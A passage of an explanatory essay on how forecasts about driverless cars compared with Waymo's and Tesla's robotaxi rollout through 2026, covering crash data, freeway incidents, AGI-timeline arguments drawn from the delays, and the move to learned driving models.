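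A simple calculation supports Christiano. Suppose an AI system writes a correct program nine times out of ten, each attempt costs a dollar, and tests catch every failure. A correct program then costs $1.11 on average, whereas a car that completes nine trips out of ten is useless. But real tests miss some failures, and a company that lets software move money or change medical records before anyone checks its work is in much the same position as a passenger in a driverless car. How far the lesson of driving applies to other jobs therefore depends on how much of the work can be checked before it does harm, and on whether employers check it. Karpathy, who had worked on both kinds of system, later judged software to be more like driving than Christiano did.

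Christiano also gave a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert would have. His experience with the cars had lowered his estimate, but not below 30%. He thought he should have given roughly the same probability in 2016 for the ten cities, although that deadline was about seven years away and this one was ten.

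He saw two differences between the cases. He had spent 10 to 20 hours reading about cars before he bet on them, but thousands of hours thinking about advanced AI. People who worked on cars had also told him his estimate was too high, while the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% by 2033 was too low.

Both differences are less reassuring than they seem. One reader answered that more hours don't help someone whose basic picture is wrong. The experts' agreement is a better argument, but Christiano chose which experts to respect. He tried to go by their track records, but people tend to respect those who think as they do. The car engineers' scepticism was also more credible because it went against their employers' interests, whereas an AI researcher's optimism about AI does not. The researchers may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the engineers' doubts were.

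### The missing robotaxis of December 2023

Confidence that driverless cars were about to spread was probably lowest at the end of 2023, after Cruise lost its licence. That December, Yarrow Bouchard (2023) posted *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people expected AGI soon. Bouchard asked how likely it was that no company would have reached Level 5 by 2023 if AGI were going to arrive by 2030 or 2035. Bouchard thought it unlikely, because driving ought to be one of the things AI masters early on the way to mastering everything.

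This improves on Brooks's argument because it depends on how surprising the delay is, which can be quantified. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance of AGI by 2035, and thinks the chance of still having no Level 5 car in 2023 was 50% if AGI arrives by 2035 and 95% if it doesn't. The absence of Level 5 cars should then lower the forecast to about 18%. If the 50% were 90% instead, the forecast would drop only to 29%. The size of the drop depends mostly on how likely Level 5 cars were to exist by 2023 if AGI arrives by 2035.

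Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, replied that AGI could arrive by 2035 even if no one was close to it in 2023. Twelve years before the exchange, in December 2011, AlexNet did not exist and most AI researchers ignored neural networks, so a whole branch of AI could grow from almost nothing in that time. Bouchard called this a great comment, and it does support a number nearer to 90% than to 50%. But the same argument works for almost any technology, and in December 2011 it would have made Level 5 self-driving by 2023 look perfectly possible. Byrnes seems to have been aware of this, since he said he was arguing only against confident scepticism.

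Chris Leong, another member of the forum, argued that people learned little from the cars that they didn't already know. Anyone who had used generative AI knew it was very unreliable, and a forecaster who had allowed for that shouldn't allow for it again because of the cars. He thought the main question was whether AI could find some way of improving itself that would overcome the unreliability, and he didn't see why the absence of robotaxis should count strongly against that.

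Bouchard had already listed six ways in which the argument might fail and rated each of them.

| Why AGI might be close even though the cars were late | Bouchard's rating |
|---|---|
| Driving needs AGI, or something near it | Highly plausible |
| AI improves so fast that AGI would follow soon after Level 5 | Moderately plausible |
| No collection of driving data is as large as the internet | Fairly implausible, because Tesla has one |
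| Robotics is too hard, or AGI doesn't need it | Highly implausible |
| The computer in a car is too small for a large network | The most plausible |
| Cars can't learn by trial and error as language models do | Somewhat plausible |

The claim in the top row, that driving needs AGI, would defeat the argument if it were true, because the lack of Level 5 cars in 2023 would then show only that AGI had not arrived, which everyone knew. Waymo's service in Phoenix is evidence against that claim, at least for a car that stays within a limited area.

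Bouchard took the point about small computers from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected AGI very soon. Kokotajlo had calculated how much a Tesla's chip reduced the car's range. The chip used about 36 watts, so over ten hours of driving it took 0.36 of the battery's 55 kilowatt-hours, or under 1% of the range. A network ten times as large would take about 6.5%, and one a hundred times as large would take 65%. These figures leave out the price of the chips. Language models run in data centres and had improved largely by getting bigger, but the networks in cars could not grow nearly as much.

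Bouchard wondered why Tesla didn't fill the boot of one car with processors to see whether that worked. If the prototype had driven perfectly, even if it was far too expensive to sell, it would have shown that model size was the obstacle. Continued mistakes would have pointed to data or method. Nobody in the exchange knew of a company that had tried this.

Optimistic forecasters could also be hasty with the evidence. In August 2023, readers told Kokotajlo that the total distance Cruise's cars had driven was growing about tenfold a year. One reader extrapolated the trend to nearly a trillion miles by the end of 2027 but said growth would probably slow. Kokotajlo concluded that robotaxis were easier than he had thought, but two months later Cruise's cars were off the road.

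When Bouchard asked the same question on another forum, one reader replied that he could hail a robotaxi, as could people in San Francisco, Phoenix and six Chinese cities. He was answering Bouchard's title, which was about a Level 4 service, although the argument itself was about Level 5.

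## Driverless service from 2023 to 2026, and how late the forecasts were

At the end of 2023, Waymo was the only company still running a large driverless taxi service in the United States. Three years later it carries passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas, and Tesla sells rides in a car with no steering wheel. Several milestones that forecasters argued about during the stall have now been reached, and their dates are known.

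### Rides, cars and miles

Waymo announces its weekly paid rides irregularly and in round numbers. It was giving about 50,000 a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 in early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | – |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4.7 months |
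| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |
| November 2026 | "Over 500,000" | Unknown |

If Waymo's weekly rides had kept growing after April 2025 at the rate of the previous eleven months, they would have reached 1.25 million by March 2026, but the actual number was less than half that.

Waymo's target for the end of 2026 was one million rides a week. In November, eight months after Waymo first reached 500,000, InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* still gave the figure as "over 500,000". That is only a lower bound, but exact data from California suggest that the total had not grown much beyond it. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculated from the state regulator's figures that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September. That was a record, and 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the previous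 peak in April. Rides had dropped to about 288,000 a week in July and August. Waymo's cars were off the freeways until the end of July and returned only gradually.

Subtracting California's April peak from 500,000 leaves roughly 170,000 weekly rides in the other states that spring. For the national total to reach one million with California at its September level, the other states would need about 640,000, nearly four times as many. Waymo opened many new areas in 2026, but if it had come close to a million weekly rides, it would probably have stopped quoting the 500,000 figure.

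Waymo's fleet grew faster than its ridership. It had 1,500 cars in May 2025 (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*) and about 3,900 in June 2026, a doubling time of a little over nine months. Some of the added cars seem to have gone without passengers. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. He thinks the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were driving around areas Waymo was about to open.

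Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter. If its miles are split between states in the same proportions as its rides, it drives about 190 million miles a year nationally, or one in every 17,000 miles driven. Waymo's mileage would have to double almost eleven times to reach a tenth of all American driving. That would take about ten years if each doubling took 11 months, and about 18 years at the rate its California mileage grew in the year to September 2026.

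### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of every car. In October Musk promised 500 cars in the city by the end of the year, but in November he promised only to double the fleet of about 30. In January 2026 Brooks concluded that Tesla was not on the way to running a real taxi service, and that its planned car without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment.

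Tesla proved him wrong about the car within eight months. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, two-seaters that have no steering wheel or pedals. In November it added Dallas, where it had been running Model Ys without supervisors since April, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit on the day the Austin service began. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit examines how Tesla satisfied itself that a car without manual controls meets federal standards written for cars that have them. The audit tells us little about how well the Cybercab drives.

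There is little evidence yet on how well the Cybercab drives. Tesla reported eight Cybercab crashes in the first two months, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). Four involved driverless taxis in Austin, all moving at under 5 miles an hour, and injured nobody. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and supervising drivers, one of which was going 53 miles an hour in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld its descriptions of those four as confidential business information. The crash count doesn't give a crash rate without the number of miles driven.

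Musk had predicted that fully autonomous cars would cover a quarter to a half of the United States by the end of 2026. Reuters reported in *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (The Standard, 2026) that some of Tesla's robotaxis still carried human safety monitors in October. In late November the Cybercab served two cities in Texas.

Zoox was much smaller than Waymo at the start of 2026. According to Brooks, it offered free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied, using vehicles without steering wheels. He put Zoox about two years behind Waymo and doubted that it had the money to expand as fast.

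China has the only other driverless services of comparable size. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, as many as Waymo had reported that April. Chinese regulators have been more cautious about self-driving cars intended for sale to the public. In late 2025 they approved two of the nine carmakers that had applied, and limited self-driving to short stretches of highway where the cars may not change lanes by themselves.

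### What the crash record can show

Waymo's latest safety analysis, published in September 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever caused them, with an estimate for human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo's reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
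| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

Waymo estimates that the 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes with injuries. Its cars therefore had about 185 such crashes (0.7 per million miles), while human drivers would have had about 1,025 over the same distance (3.8 per million miles).

Waymo did the counting and chose the benchmark, and its researchers also wrote a 2025 peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles. Outsiders have good reason to want an independent study. But an error in the benchmark is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the estimate for human drivers would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than people.

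Two other counts give the 82% figure some support, but neither includes a comparison with human drivers, so they can't confirm it. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* reviewed federal crash reports and found that Waymo's crashes in the county tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while its crashes per mile fell. Of its 2026 crashes there, about 80% caused no apparent injury and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury. Hubbard calculates 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter from the California regulator's count, which includes any contact, however slight. That is the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record.

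Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than people, and Waymo had driven almost that many by June 2026. Even one death, whoever was to blame, would be too many to show this, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have one death or none in that distance about 21% of the time.

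If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles of driving would give the company an 87% chance of showing, with the usual 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. At its current pace, Waymo would reach that mileage in early 2028, and sooner if it keeps growing. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would have needed 26 years to drive that far.

### School buses, floods and closed lanes

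Crash rates don't count dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, and Waymo had several such incidents in a year. Federal regulators began investigating its cars in October 2025 for driving past stopped school buses, and in December Waymo recalled about 3,000 of them over the problem. Such recalls are usually software updates that don't require taking the cars to a garage. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo later issued a recall over standing water.

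Problems on freeways lasted longest. Waymo began carrying passengers on them in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled the whole fleet. It told regulators that the software might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or might not recognise the construction zone. The cars returned to freeways at the end of July, after an update.

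On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere else. Only five of its 15 areas had freeway driving, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

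Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". "Isolated" is hard to accept, since the same mistake came back after a recall meant to correct it. Lane closures are too common to belong to the long tail, and Waymo's engineers had spent the summer on them. Koopman's warning that a fix may not work therefore applies better here than the argument about unseen situations. The ban also suggests how far a service with a good safety record on city streets may be from driving everywhere. At freeway speed, everyone has much less time to react when a car misreads a cone, including the people on foot behind the cones.

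Several cars made the same error in the same place because the whole fleet runs the same software. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the other drivers on the road usually don't make the same mistake.

### The San Francisco power cut

Shared software caused more obvious disruption on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and with so many signals out, the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

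In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every ten hours on average, so staff get about 100 requests an hour. If the cars run into trouble independently, requests will exceed 130 in less than one hour in 500, and a company with enough staff to handle 130 would look well prepared. But if traffic lights fail across the city, and each car reaches ten dark junctions an hour and asks for help at one in twenty of them, staff get another 500 requests an hour. They fall hundreds of requests behind, and each car waiting for an answer holds up the cars behind it, some of which are also waiting for answers.

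Each question was a sensible precaution, and no car had to do anything especially wrong for this to happen. Waymo explained that it had introduced the checks out of caution when the service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. But the checks relied on the assumption that the cars wouldn't all need help at once, which proved wrong.

Estimates of reliability from total mileage rest on a similar assumption. A hundred million miles on ordinary days are plenty of evidence about ordinary driving, but evidence about city-wide blackouts has to come from blackouts, and Waymo's large fleet in San Francisco had been through one. The same is true of earthquakes, floods and mobile network failures. Brooks worries particularly about an earthquake, when remote staff might be looking after themselves and the cars might have no signal.

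Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions with fewer requests to remote workers. Brooks thinks Waymo removed a safety check because it couldn't staff it. If the cars handle dark signals well, the check was unnecessary and Waymo is right to drop it. The 7,000 crossings are mild evidence that they do, although remote workers approved some of them.

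### Whether driving is solved

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that self-driving was nowhere near done. By "done" he meant so widespread that people no longer need a licence. He thought the existing services had few cars because they lost money, and suspected that they relied on more human help than passengers realise. "We haven't actually removed the person," he said, only moved them out of sight. He admitted that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system, but he still thought the approach of Tesla, his former employer, was easier to expand. A year later, Waymo operates in many more places than Tesla.

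California's figures allow a rough test of what Brooks suspected. He wrote in January that the cars were believed to need help every few miles. According to Hubbard, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or once every 206 miles. The two figures may not count the same thing, since workers may also answer questions while a car keeps moving. But if most of the help goes to stopped cars, the wage cost is small. Staff helped with about 1,760 stops a day across California. If each took five minutes, about 18 people working eight-hour shifts could have handled them, although the power cut showed why a company can't staff only for an average day.

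The number of requests per mile didn't fall between the second and third quarters. If it stays constant, requests will grow as fast as the fleet's mileage. Waymo also needs people at the car. Brooks describes gig workers who get around $20 for tasks that a taxi driver does at no extra charge, such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

Brooks also saw the software's limits outside his house, on a steep San Francisco street. A delivery lorry was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past its side, and an empty Waymo coming down the hill tried to squeeze by. He walked towards it until it backed away. It tried twice more to pass, then turned round, presumably because a remote worker had told it to. A person would have seen at once that the lorry wasn't going to move and that somebody was working behind it, but a crash count wouldn't include this failure.

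Bouchard returned to the subject in late 2025 and asked why Waymo had not deployed far more cars if driving was solved. Waymo had about 2,000 cars, seven years after agreeing to buy up to 62,000 minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguars. Bouchard also suspected that Waymo's engineers had to give every street in each new city special attention, which would make wide expansion impractical.

Waymo's later expansion counts against the second point. It went from five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 to 15 in October 2026, which would have been very hard if each one needed years of hand-fitting. The first point has held up better. The fleet has almost doubled, but it is still a small fraction of what Waymo once said it might buy. Waymo also serves only 24 square miles of Las Vegas, and in Los Angeles its cars still can't take passengers to the main airport. Uber, which books Waymo's cars in two cities,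 complained that the cars would suddenly become unavailable in bad weather, according to Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026), citing the Financial Times.

The operators mostly reply that these objections set the wrong test. When asked in June 2025 about driving anywhere a person can, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that "either you need a human driver behind the wheel, or you don't", and that the rest was nuance. He avoids predicting when Level 5 will arrive. His answer is fair as a description of the business, because a taxi company can earn enough within a city, and its passengers don't care whether the car could also cross a mountain pass in winter. But it doesn't show what the technology can do, because Waymo chooses where its cars go.

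The business has yet to make a profit. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, reports Waymo's results within a division called Other Bets, which took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Hong (2026) calculated in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the division lost about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. The loss a year earlier was $1.43 billion, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

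Those numbers are a poor guide to Waymo's finances because the division includes other businesses. The division's revenue rose only 8% in a year when Waymo's rides in California rose by about half, so either something else in the division shrank or Waymo earned less per ride. A company opening ten new areas in a year also has to pay for cars and depots before the fares come in. Waymo could therefore be making money in its older cities or making money nowhere, and Alphabet doesn't publish the figures that would show which.

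Investors remain hopeful about Waymo, which they valued at $126 billion in February 2026, when it raised $16 billion. In October it borrowed another $5 billion. The loan is slightly better evidence of Waymo's prospects than the valuation, because a lender earns only interest however well the company does, and so has little reason to lend to one that is unlikely to succeed. In this case, though, the lender may be relying on Alphabet to keep Waymo in business.

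### How late the forecasts were

Few people who predicted driverless cars named a specific milestone, so the table compares their dates with three milestones. It counts lateness from the end of the forecast year.

| Milestone | When it happened | Forecast for 2017 | Forecast for 2020 | Forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless service in one city | October 2020 | Almost 3 years late | On time | Over a year early |
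| Service in ten cities | Mid-2026 | About 8.5 years late | About 5.5 years late | About 4.5 years late |
| Driving anywhere a person can | Not by December 2026 | 9 years late so far | 6 years late so far | 5 years late so far |

The ten-city date is approximate. Waymo was in six metropolitan areas in February 2026 (Waymo, *Accelerating our global growth*, 2026). On 1 September it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing the total to 13 by Herger's count (*4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). It must have reached ten between those dates.

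Waymo took almost six years to expand from one city to ten, longer than many executives in 2016 had expected the whole project to take. A forecaster could easily have predicted the date of the first city exactly and still been wrong by five years about the tenth.

The predictions Brooks published on 1 January 2018 are easier to grade because he specified what he meant. For each event, he named a year before which it would not happen, and he has graded his predictions every January since.

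| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| The same with a wider area, in ten major cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in mid-2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 metropolitan areas |
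| Driverless taxis that stop wherever the passenger likes, within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo has offered something very close in San Francisco since 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Nobody offers this |

Many readers thought he was a pessimist in 2018, but his forecasts were far closer than the carmakers'. His forecast for ten cities was right with about a year to spare. In January 2026 he expected Waymo to finish the year in ten cities and thought it unlikely to reach 50 by 2028. Waymo finished 2026 in more than ten, but it would have to more than triple its total in 2027 to reach 50 in time.

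Brooks was badly wrong about taxis that stop where the passenger likes. He concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years before the earliest date he predicted, but he doesn't count it as a miss. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but aren't what people were promised, usually because humans are helping behind the scenes. He argues that the cars are not really driverless because they call on remote workers.

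He is right that nobody making promises in 2017 mentioned remote workers. But he created the category in January 2025, after the service existed, and it lets him score his largest error as neither right nor wrong. His original test was whether driverless taxis could do what Uber and ordinary taxis do for a passenger, and in parts of San Francisco they very nearly can. A car that drives itself but gets remote advice is driverless by the usual definition. By that definition he was too pessimistic by eight years, about as far off as the people who expected ten cities in 2017.

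Brooks is also strict with his opponents. He lists 20 executives' predictions from around 2017 and counts all 18 that have fallen due as failures, though some would pass if Waymo's service qualified as self-driving. His own forecasts are easier to satisfy. A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year fails only if it happens sooner, so a cautious forecaster can be right many times just by naming late dates. Brooks deserves credit mainly for the dates that turned out to be close, such as 2025 for ten cities.

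In July 2023, just after losing his bets, Christiano gave a median estimate of about two and a half years until the public could hail driverless taxis in ten of the 50 largest American cities. That forecast could have proved too early or too late. He had no inside knowledge, and he changed the number within a minute of posting it, which he mentioned to show that he wasn't firmly committed to it.

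His median fell in January 2026. In early February, Waymo listed six areas: Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. San Jose, which the Bay Area service covers, is big enough to count as a seventh city. Waymo reached ten large cities by 1 September at the latest, about seven months after his date. If a city counts only once anyone can use the service without an invitation, the date may be as late as 14 October, when Waymo opened San Antonio and San Diego to everybody. Events should happen later than a forecaster's median about half the time, and an error of seven to nine months over two and a half years is small.

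In 2016, with similar public information, he had given a 60% chance of ten cities within seven years, and it took about ten years. By 2023 a driverless service already existed, so he was estimating how fast a company would repeat it in more cities. He also gave a median of three and a half years, or January 2027, for a harder version in which the service must cover more than half of all commutes in each city. Waymo serves 24 square miles in Las Vegas and doesn't use freeways anywhere, so it is unlikely to meet that standard by then.

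## The move from hand-built software to large learned models

Between opening its service in Phoenix in 2020 and reaching 15 metropolitan areas in 2026, Waymo replaced much of the software that drives its cars. In the industry's older software, neural networks mainly identified what was around the car, and rules written by engineers largely determined how it responded. During the stall, some people who expected AGI soon blamed this design for the lack of robotaxis. They argued that progress towards AGI came from training one large network on a lot of data, which the car companies weren't doing. If they were right, self-driving from 2016 to 2022 was unrepresentative of deep learning, and the delay should hardly affect forecasts about systems trained that way.

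### How the older design worked

After DARPA's races, most companies split driving into a chain of separate steps. *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021), written at Lyft's self-driving unit, described this chain. A car might, for example, come up behind a delivery lorry stopped in its lane while a cyclist rides past.

Cameras, laser scanners and radar record the scene. The software locates the car by matching the sensor data to a detailed, pre-made map of the lanes and traffic rules. Neural networks detect objects like lorries and cyclists and reduce each to a few properties, such as type, position and size. The software links these properties over time to work out each object's speed, then predicts where it will be in a few seconds. Early software assumed that people would keep moving as they were, but by 2021 networks trained on recorded traffic were replacing that assumption.

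Planning, the choice of what the car should do, still relied mostly on rules. Engineers wrote a formula that penalized things such as hard braking, passing close to others and breaking traffic rules, and the planner searched for the path with the lowest total penalty. A controller then turned the path into steering and braking.

Suppose the formula gives one penalty point for each second of delay and 20 for crossing the centre line. Over the next 30 seconds, waiting behind the lorry adds 30 points and going round it with a three-second delay adds 23, so the car goes round. But with the same penalties, it would also go round a queue of cars at a red light. The engineers therefore add a 50-point penalty for overtaking a queue, and now the car gets stuck behind any lorry parked near a traffic light. Each correction is sensible but creates new cases that someone has to find on the road.

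Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has described the same difficulty. He said Tesla had liked separate modules because they were easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

The chain also lost information between steps. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke et al., 2021) points out that a fixed list of object types may not cope with a pedestrian walking a bicycle. The woman whom Uber's car killed in Tempe was walking a bicycle, and the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so the planner couldn't use them, however good its rules were.

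### Two diagnoses from 2021

Jain and colleagues blamed the industry's slow progress on too much hand-engineering, too much reliance on road tests, and expensive cars. Moving to a new city could take person-years of adjusting the formula. Engineers had to wait days or weeks for a road test to show whether a change had worked, and they couldn't repeat the test exactly. Replaying old recordings was quicker but misleading. If the new software drove more slowly than the recorded car had, the recorded traffic behind would run into it, causing a crash that real drivers would have avoided.

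They proposed making every step learnable, including planning, and training the whole system on recordings of human driving. A simulator trained on real traffic would replace most road tests. They thought the training might take hundreds of millions of miles of recordings, which only ordinary cars with cheap sensors could supply. But cheap sensors detected much less. On a standard test of detecting cars, software scored 22% with a single camera and 75% with a high-resolution laser scanner.

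Hawke and colleagues, who worked for the London start-up Wayve, considered regulation, cost and the effort of safety engineering as causes of the delay, but concluded that the main cause was the software's inability to cope quickly with new situations. They thought that perception was already good enough and that prediction and planning were the weak parts. They called the planner, which followed hand-written rules, an expert system, a type of program already known to be brittle. Their evidence that planning was the bottleneck was weaker. They cited the number of papers and datasets on predicting motion that companies had published since 2018, but researchers also crowd into a subject when a new method makes it easier.

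Both groups stood to gain from their conclusions. Wayve was selling the approach that its paper recommended. Lyft could easily have put cheap cameras in the ordinary cars on its network, although it sold its self-driving unit that year. Jain and colleagues also wrote that real deployment "still seems a distant future", when Waymo had been running a public driverless service for months.

Their technical forecasts have since proved fairly accurate. Waymo and Tesla have both moved to learned planning, and Waymo trains its software in a learned simulator. The forecast about cheap sensors is still in dispute, because Waymo keeps its laser scanners and radar while Tesla relies on cameras. The forecast that road experience would matter less looks wrong, at least at Waymo, which still treats driverless miles as indispensable.

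### Waymo's scaling study

A language model's prediction error falls as a power law in the computing used to train it, so each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by about the same factor. Nobody had established that driving would follow the same pattern, and if it didn't, replacing hand-written rules with a large network might achieve little.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues tested this at Waymo with about 500,000 hours of human driving. (A more detailed table in the paper gives 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles.) Their networks received five seconds of a traffic scene and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users, one small movement at a time, much as a language model predicts the next word. They trained 84 networks with 900,000 to 118 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest training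 budget was more than 100 times the smallest.

Baniodeh and colleagues measured loss, which is lower when a network assigns a higher probability to what road users actually did. Loss fell roughly as a power law as training computing increased. To get the best result from a given amount of computing, the number of parameters should grow as the 0.63 power of computing and the number of training examples as the 0.44 power. Ten times the computing therefore calls for a network about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computing, the best driving network was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. The researchers suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so it takes a lot of driving data to include enough of the less common situations.

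A network can predict recorded traffic well and still drive badly, because its own small mistakes lead it into situations that the recordings don't contain. Open-loop tests compare a network's output with a recording. In closed-loop tests, the software drives and the simulated traffic can react. Earlier studies had often found that good open-loop results didn't carry over to closed-loop driving. Baniodeh and colleagues gave each network a route and let it drive in 30-second simulations. They counted a run as a failure if the network caused a collision or traveled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute grew, along a curve similar to the one for loss. The two kinds of test may have agreed better here because this study changed little except scale, whereas the earlier ones had compared networks of different designs.

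This is good evidence that scale helps with driving, but it isn't a measured crash rate. A car that waits sensibly where a person went ahead can count as a failure. Ordinary driving also dominates the average loss, so the loss could fall a lot without much improvement in the rare situations that matter most for safety. At the average speed in the data, 30 seconds of driving covers about a tenth of a mile, so a million simulations would cover only about 100,000 miles, while Americans report one crash per 526,000 miles. The researchers chose varied and interesting scenes, which makes each simulation more informative than an ordinary tenth of a mile, but nobody knows how to convert the failures into crashes.

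The curves also fitted better with a constant added, a level that more computing can't get below. Suppose a network fails in ten of every thousand scenes, four of those failures are due to the constant, and each tenfold increase in computing halves the rest. The failures fall from ten to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, toward four. The constant may reflect the real unpredictability of traffic, or it may come from the limited data and simplified scene descriptions the networks received, in which case better inputs would lower it.

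A test outside Waymo reached the limits of its data sooner. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained similar but smaller networks on Waymo's public dataset. Increasing the size from 5.3 to 11.6 million parameters lowered the loss on the training scenes from 1.43 to 1.37, but the loss on new scenes rose slightly, from 1.48 to 1.49, because the larger network was beginning to memorise its examples. The two studies are compatible, since larger networks can keep improving results only if a company has enough data to train them.

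Waymo's record of far fewer crashes than human drivers is better evidence of safety than either study. But Waymo changed its software repeatedly while building that record, so the record can't show how much the learned models contributed.

### The software in the cars now

"End-to-end" has two meanings, and companies benefit from mixing them up. An end-to-end model is a single network that takes in sensor data and produces driving actions. Engineers can also train several connected networks end to end, so that an error in the final driving decision leads to adjustments in all of them, including the networks that process the camera images. Waymo's software is end-to-end in the training sense, while Tesla and Wayve present theirs as end-to-end models.

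Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the design used in its commercial fleet. One network quickly combines camera, laser and radar data and locates objects. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this network can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. A third network uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and choose a path. Separate software then checks the path.

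Waymo calls its large underlying model a world model, meaning that it predicts how a scene will develop. Waymo also uses it to simulate traffic and to find bad driving in its records. The simulated traffic reacts to the car, which avoids the problem Jain and colleagues had described with replayed recordings.

Waymo had also tried something closer to a single network with EMMA, a research prototype built on Gemini that planned a path from camera images. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026 that a model of this kind drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but is "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs. He added that it might be enough for driver assistance, which doesn't need to be nearly as reliable. A good demonstration has become very easy to build, but by his account most of the work still comes afterwards.

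The computer in the car limits which models companies can use. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 44 feet in a second, so a model that takes an extra second to answer is no help when a child runs into the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that models combining vision and language are too slow for real-time control and too poor at judging space. Waymo's best models are also too big for its cars, so it trains smaller ones to imitate them, a technique called distillation. This partly supports the suggestion Bouchard found most plausible in 2023, that small on-board computers were holding the cars back. But the computer can't be the whole explanation, because Waymo ran driverless cars with the computers it had. The scaling study even suggests that the best networks for predicting traffic are fairly small, although those networks received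 a ready-made description of the scene and didn't have to interpret camera images.

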